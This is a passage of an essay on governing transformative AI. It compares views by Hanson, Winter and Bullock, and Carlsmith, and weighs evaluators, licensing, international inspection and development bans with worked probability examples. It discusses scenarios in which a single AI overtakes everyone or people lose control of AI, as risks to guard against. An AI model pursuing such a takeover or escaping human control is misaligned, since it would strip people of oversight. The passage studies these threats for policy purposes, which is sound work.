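Hanson rejects much of the reasoning behind the third step. He sees no reason why immortality should lead to stable values or a takeover. Bacteria, which biologists considered immortal until recently, compete all the time. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members and still change their values greatly, and software does not die, but it changes and decays. He thinks one set of values could rule permanently only if a single AI improved so fast that it overtook everyone else, which he has long doubted will happen. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in about a billion years.

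His other criticism of the lock-in paradox is that creating central powers to regulate competition would probably make values converge much faster than competition itself, which may make them converge in the long run. He suspects that many people favour such powers because they believe they know the best values and fear those values would lose in open competition.

In response to the first criticism, Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could compare AI systems with stored originals and replace any that had drifted. They concede that they cannot show they have excluded every source of drift. Even if Hanson is right about values, extinction is permanent, and the case for guarding against it doesn't depend on any AI keeping its goals for a million years.

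His point about central powers is harder to answer, but it applies more to stronger institutions. An inspectorate that can only test and report has little power to limit competition between values, compared with a world authority that can close laboratories.

### Build capacity first

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, recommend what they call radical optionality. In the short term, governments should avoid heavy regulation and quickly build the ability to regulate well. The institute published the essay in April 2026, and LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), its announcement, gives the full title as *Radical Optionality: Governing Transformative AI Under Uncertainty*. The argument makes four assumptions:

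- AI may bring a change at least as great as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what abilities, benefits and dangers it will bring.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- Building the necessary institutions takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology arrives.

The essay proposes that developers report to a federal agency, publish their safety policies and submit to audits. It also calls for protecting employees who warn the government about serious dangers, improving security against theft, and paying enough to bring experts into public service. These measures would cost companies little. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule, which later officials abandoned, that would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The proposed spending is more radical. The essay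 argues that if AI may matter as much as it supposes, a programme with only a 5 per cent chance of helping would still be worth many times its cost.

They apply the same reasoning to the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a bill in 2025. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress would probably not have reversed the ban or replaced it with a federal rule. The ban would have entrenched the absence of rules. They would let Congress override state laws only after it has decided how to deal with the problem those laws address.

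Winter and Bullock's strategy binds later governments very little, and its main creations, information and expertise, are useful to majorities that want opposite policies. It therefore resembles an enabling rule. Its weakness is that an agency with excellent information but no power to stop a launch must persuade Congress to act, and a Congress that passes 27 laws a year may take too long. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because they fear abuse. They accept that substantive regulation may become necessary once transformative systems are close, but by then the leading companies may be harder to regulate.

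### The ability to stop

Carlsmith would prepare directly, by "building the brakes", so that societies can stop AI development if the evidence shows that they must. He doesn't claim that the time to stop has come. But safety research takes time, and in some realistic scenarios people will lose control of AI unless they slow its development. He says that people who admit such scenarios but oppose any restraint are in effect planning to die in them.

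He prefers a staged regime in which developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, with a process for approving those who did. He is sceptical of regimes that can only prohibit, because they leave no room for safety research on real systems or for harmless uses, and because fewer governments are likely to adopt them.

The ability to slow or stop AI development would in theory only add to people's options, but in practice somebody has to control it. Carlsmith's main concern about restraint is that it may concentrate power, especially if one country enforces it through military superiority or if governments merge AI development into one project. He also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. He still supports serious work on restraint, but rejects the view that people who care about AI safety should stop trying to make AI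 systems safe and campaign only for a ban.

Another middle position is that people should first end the period in which a single project could destroy everyone, and make no lasting choices about humanity's future until then. Later generations would then decide without time pressure, and the people who handled the emergency would influence the outcome as little as they could. If the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent, slavery might never have ended, and people today have no better reason than the Romans had to trust that their own morals are complete.

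This order is attractive because waiting loses little once the danger has passed. MacAskill applies the idea to space. Whoever claims other star systems first might hold them indefinitely if defence is much easier than attack, so Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying large-scale settlement and restricting early grabs for resources. The handover is difficult because a group strong enough to end the danger would also be strong enough to keep power afterwards, and its first years in charge could be the first stage in MacAskill's sequence. Good intentions at the start offer little assurance, because the people who have to give up the power may not be the people who promised to.

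### Four institutions

Binding pays when the danger it removes outweighs the expected cost of a mistaken rule. Four institutions that people have proposed score very differently.

| Institution | Choices it protects | Choices it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator with a right of access | The public and legislature can respond to a danger while there is time | Developers can no longer keep dangerous findings to themselves |
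| Licensing authority | A society can refuse a dangerous system, and careful firms can stay careful without losing to domestic rivals | Developers need permission, and some may be unable to release a system at all |
| International inspection body | States can hold back without having to guess what rivals are doing | States lose some secrecy and some freedom to build |
| Open-ended development ban | People keep the choice of whether to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human | People lose the benefits of such systems, and later majorities may be unable to lift the ban |

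The independent evaluator has the strongest case for entrenchment now. If keeping the power to choose is worth 100, and an evaluator cuts the chance of losing it only from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, the evaluator is worth having as long as its mistakes do less than about 1.1 of harm on average. It cannot stop anyone from acting, so a mistaken report wastes time and damages reputations, and a later report can correct it. The evaluator's right of access needs to be in a statute because companies have already promised outsiders broad access and then reportedly withheld part of it.

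Leicht mentions the US National Transportation Safety Board as a model. It can compel people to give evidence about accidents but cannot regulate. He also argues that expert outside evaluators would weaken the claim that only intelligence agencies can do the job. The conclusion would change if tests could not reveal the dangers that matter. If an official evaluator's tests were as inconclusive as Anthropic's biology tests, they might reassure people who ought to worry.

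A licensing authority deals with competition inside one country, because it binds every developer there at once. Carlsmith compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft without building any, and thinks developers whose failure could kill everyone should have to satisfy a neutral third party first. Winter and Bullock oppose licensing that would admit only AI systems already proven safe, because they think it is too early to write the rules.

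Much depends on how well the authority can recognise a dangerous system. Suppose one model in twenty is dangerous, and the authority's test catches 80 per cent of those but also fails 20 per cent of the safe ones. It will then block nearly five safe models for each dangerous one. A test that is right 95 per cent of the time for both safe and dangerous models will block one safe model for each dangerous one. Blocking five safe models may be justified to prevent a catastrophe, but not to prevent an ordinary accident. Until the tests improve, a legislature could pass a licensing law that takes effect only when developers reach a stated level of capability. It could entrench the duty to publish reasons and the right to appeal, and keep the safety standard itself easy to change.

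An international inspection body addresses rivalry between countries, which a national law cannot. Carlsmith gives an example of why inspection might be enough. If a country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction, and otherwise it leads the world order. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10 per cent, and the resulting order is somewhere between one the country leads and one its rival leads.

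Suppose a country values its own order at 100, its rival's at 40 and one midway between them at 70. Rushing against a patient rival is worth 50, and joint patience is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63, so each side will wait if it knows that the other is waiting. If the middle order is always worth the average of the other two, waiting remains the better choice as long as the country values its rival's order at more than about 11. Inspectors can show each side that the other is waiting. That would not be enough for a government that thinks its rival's victory is almost as bad as extinction, or for one that doesn't believe in the danger.

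Inspectors can also track advanced AI chips, which depend on a few companies and large data centres, much more easily than better algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty against it. Approving new systems is harder still, because inspectors would need to see each country's most valuable secrets, and some inspectors might work for rival countries.

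These limits suggest that an agreement would work for a few years but probably not for decades. Long notice periods would protect it against members leaving suddenly, while a majority of members could keep the power to revise or end it. The case for such an agreement would be much stronger if engineers found a way to verify a system's safety without revealing how it works. It would be weaker if inspection required surveillance of individual researchers everywhere, since a permanent world government could use that surveillance just as well.

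An open-ended ban has the weakest case for entrenchment, though not because the danger is small. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, its probability is 10 per cent, and a perfect ban removes all of that danger, the ban is worth having only if the expected loss from a mistaken ban is below 10. If forgoing the benefits of superintelligence forever would be a loss of 50, the chance that the ban is mistaken must be below 20 per cent. With a danger of 50 per cent, the ban's expected benefit would equal its expected loss even if it were certain to be mistaken. The size of the danger could therefore change the verdict, and experts disagree widely about it.

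A temporary pause is easier to justify. Carlsmith compares how much a pause would lower the risk from AI each year with the background risks that safe superintelligence might remove. He puts the background risks at about 0.75 per cent a year for an individual's death and 0.1 per cent for a catastrophe that ends or cripples civilisation. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and each year of research removes a fifth of what remains. The pause is then worthwhile for eight years if judged against the risk of individual death, and for seventeen if judged against the risk to civilisation, by which time the remaining risk from AI is about 0.5 per cent. Carlsmith therefore objects to requiring formal proof of safety before any pause can end. If safety research could make no progress during the pause, even the first year would be hard to justify in this way.

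A ban that lapsed every few years unless its members renewed it would protect the same choice for as long as they agreed the danger was real. But they would have to renegotiate it each time, and one government with a secret project could refuse to renew.
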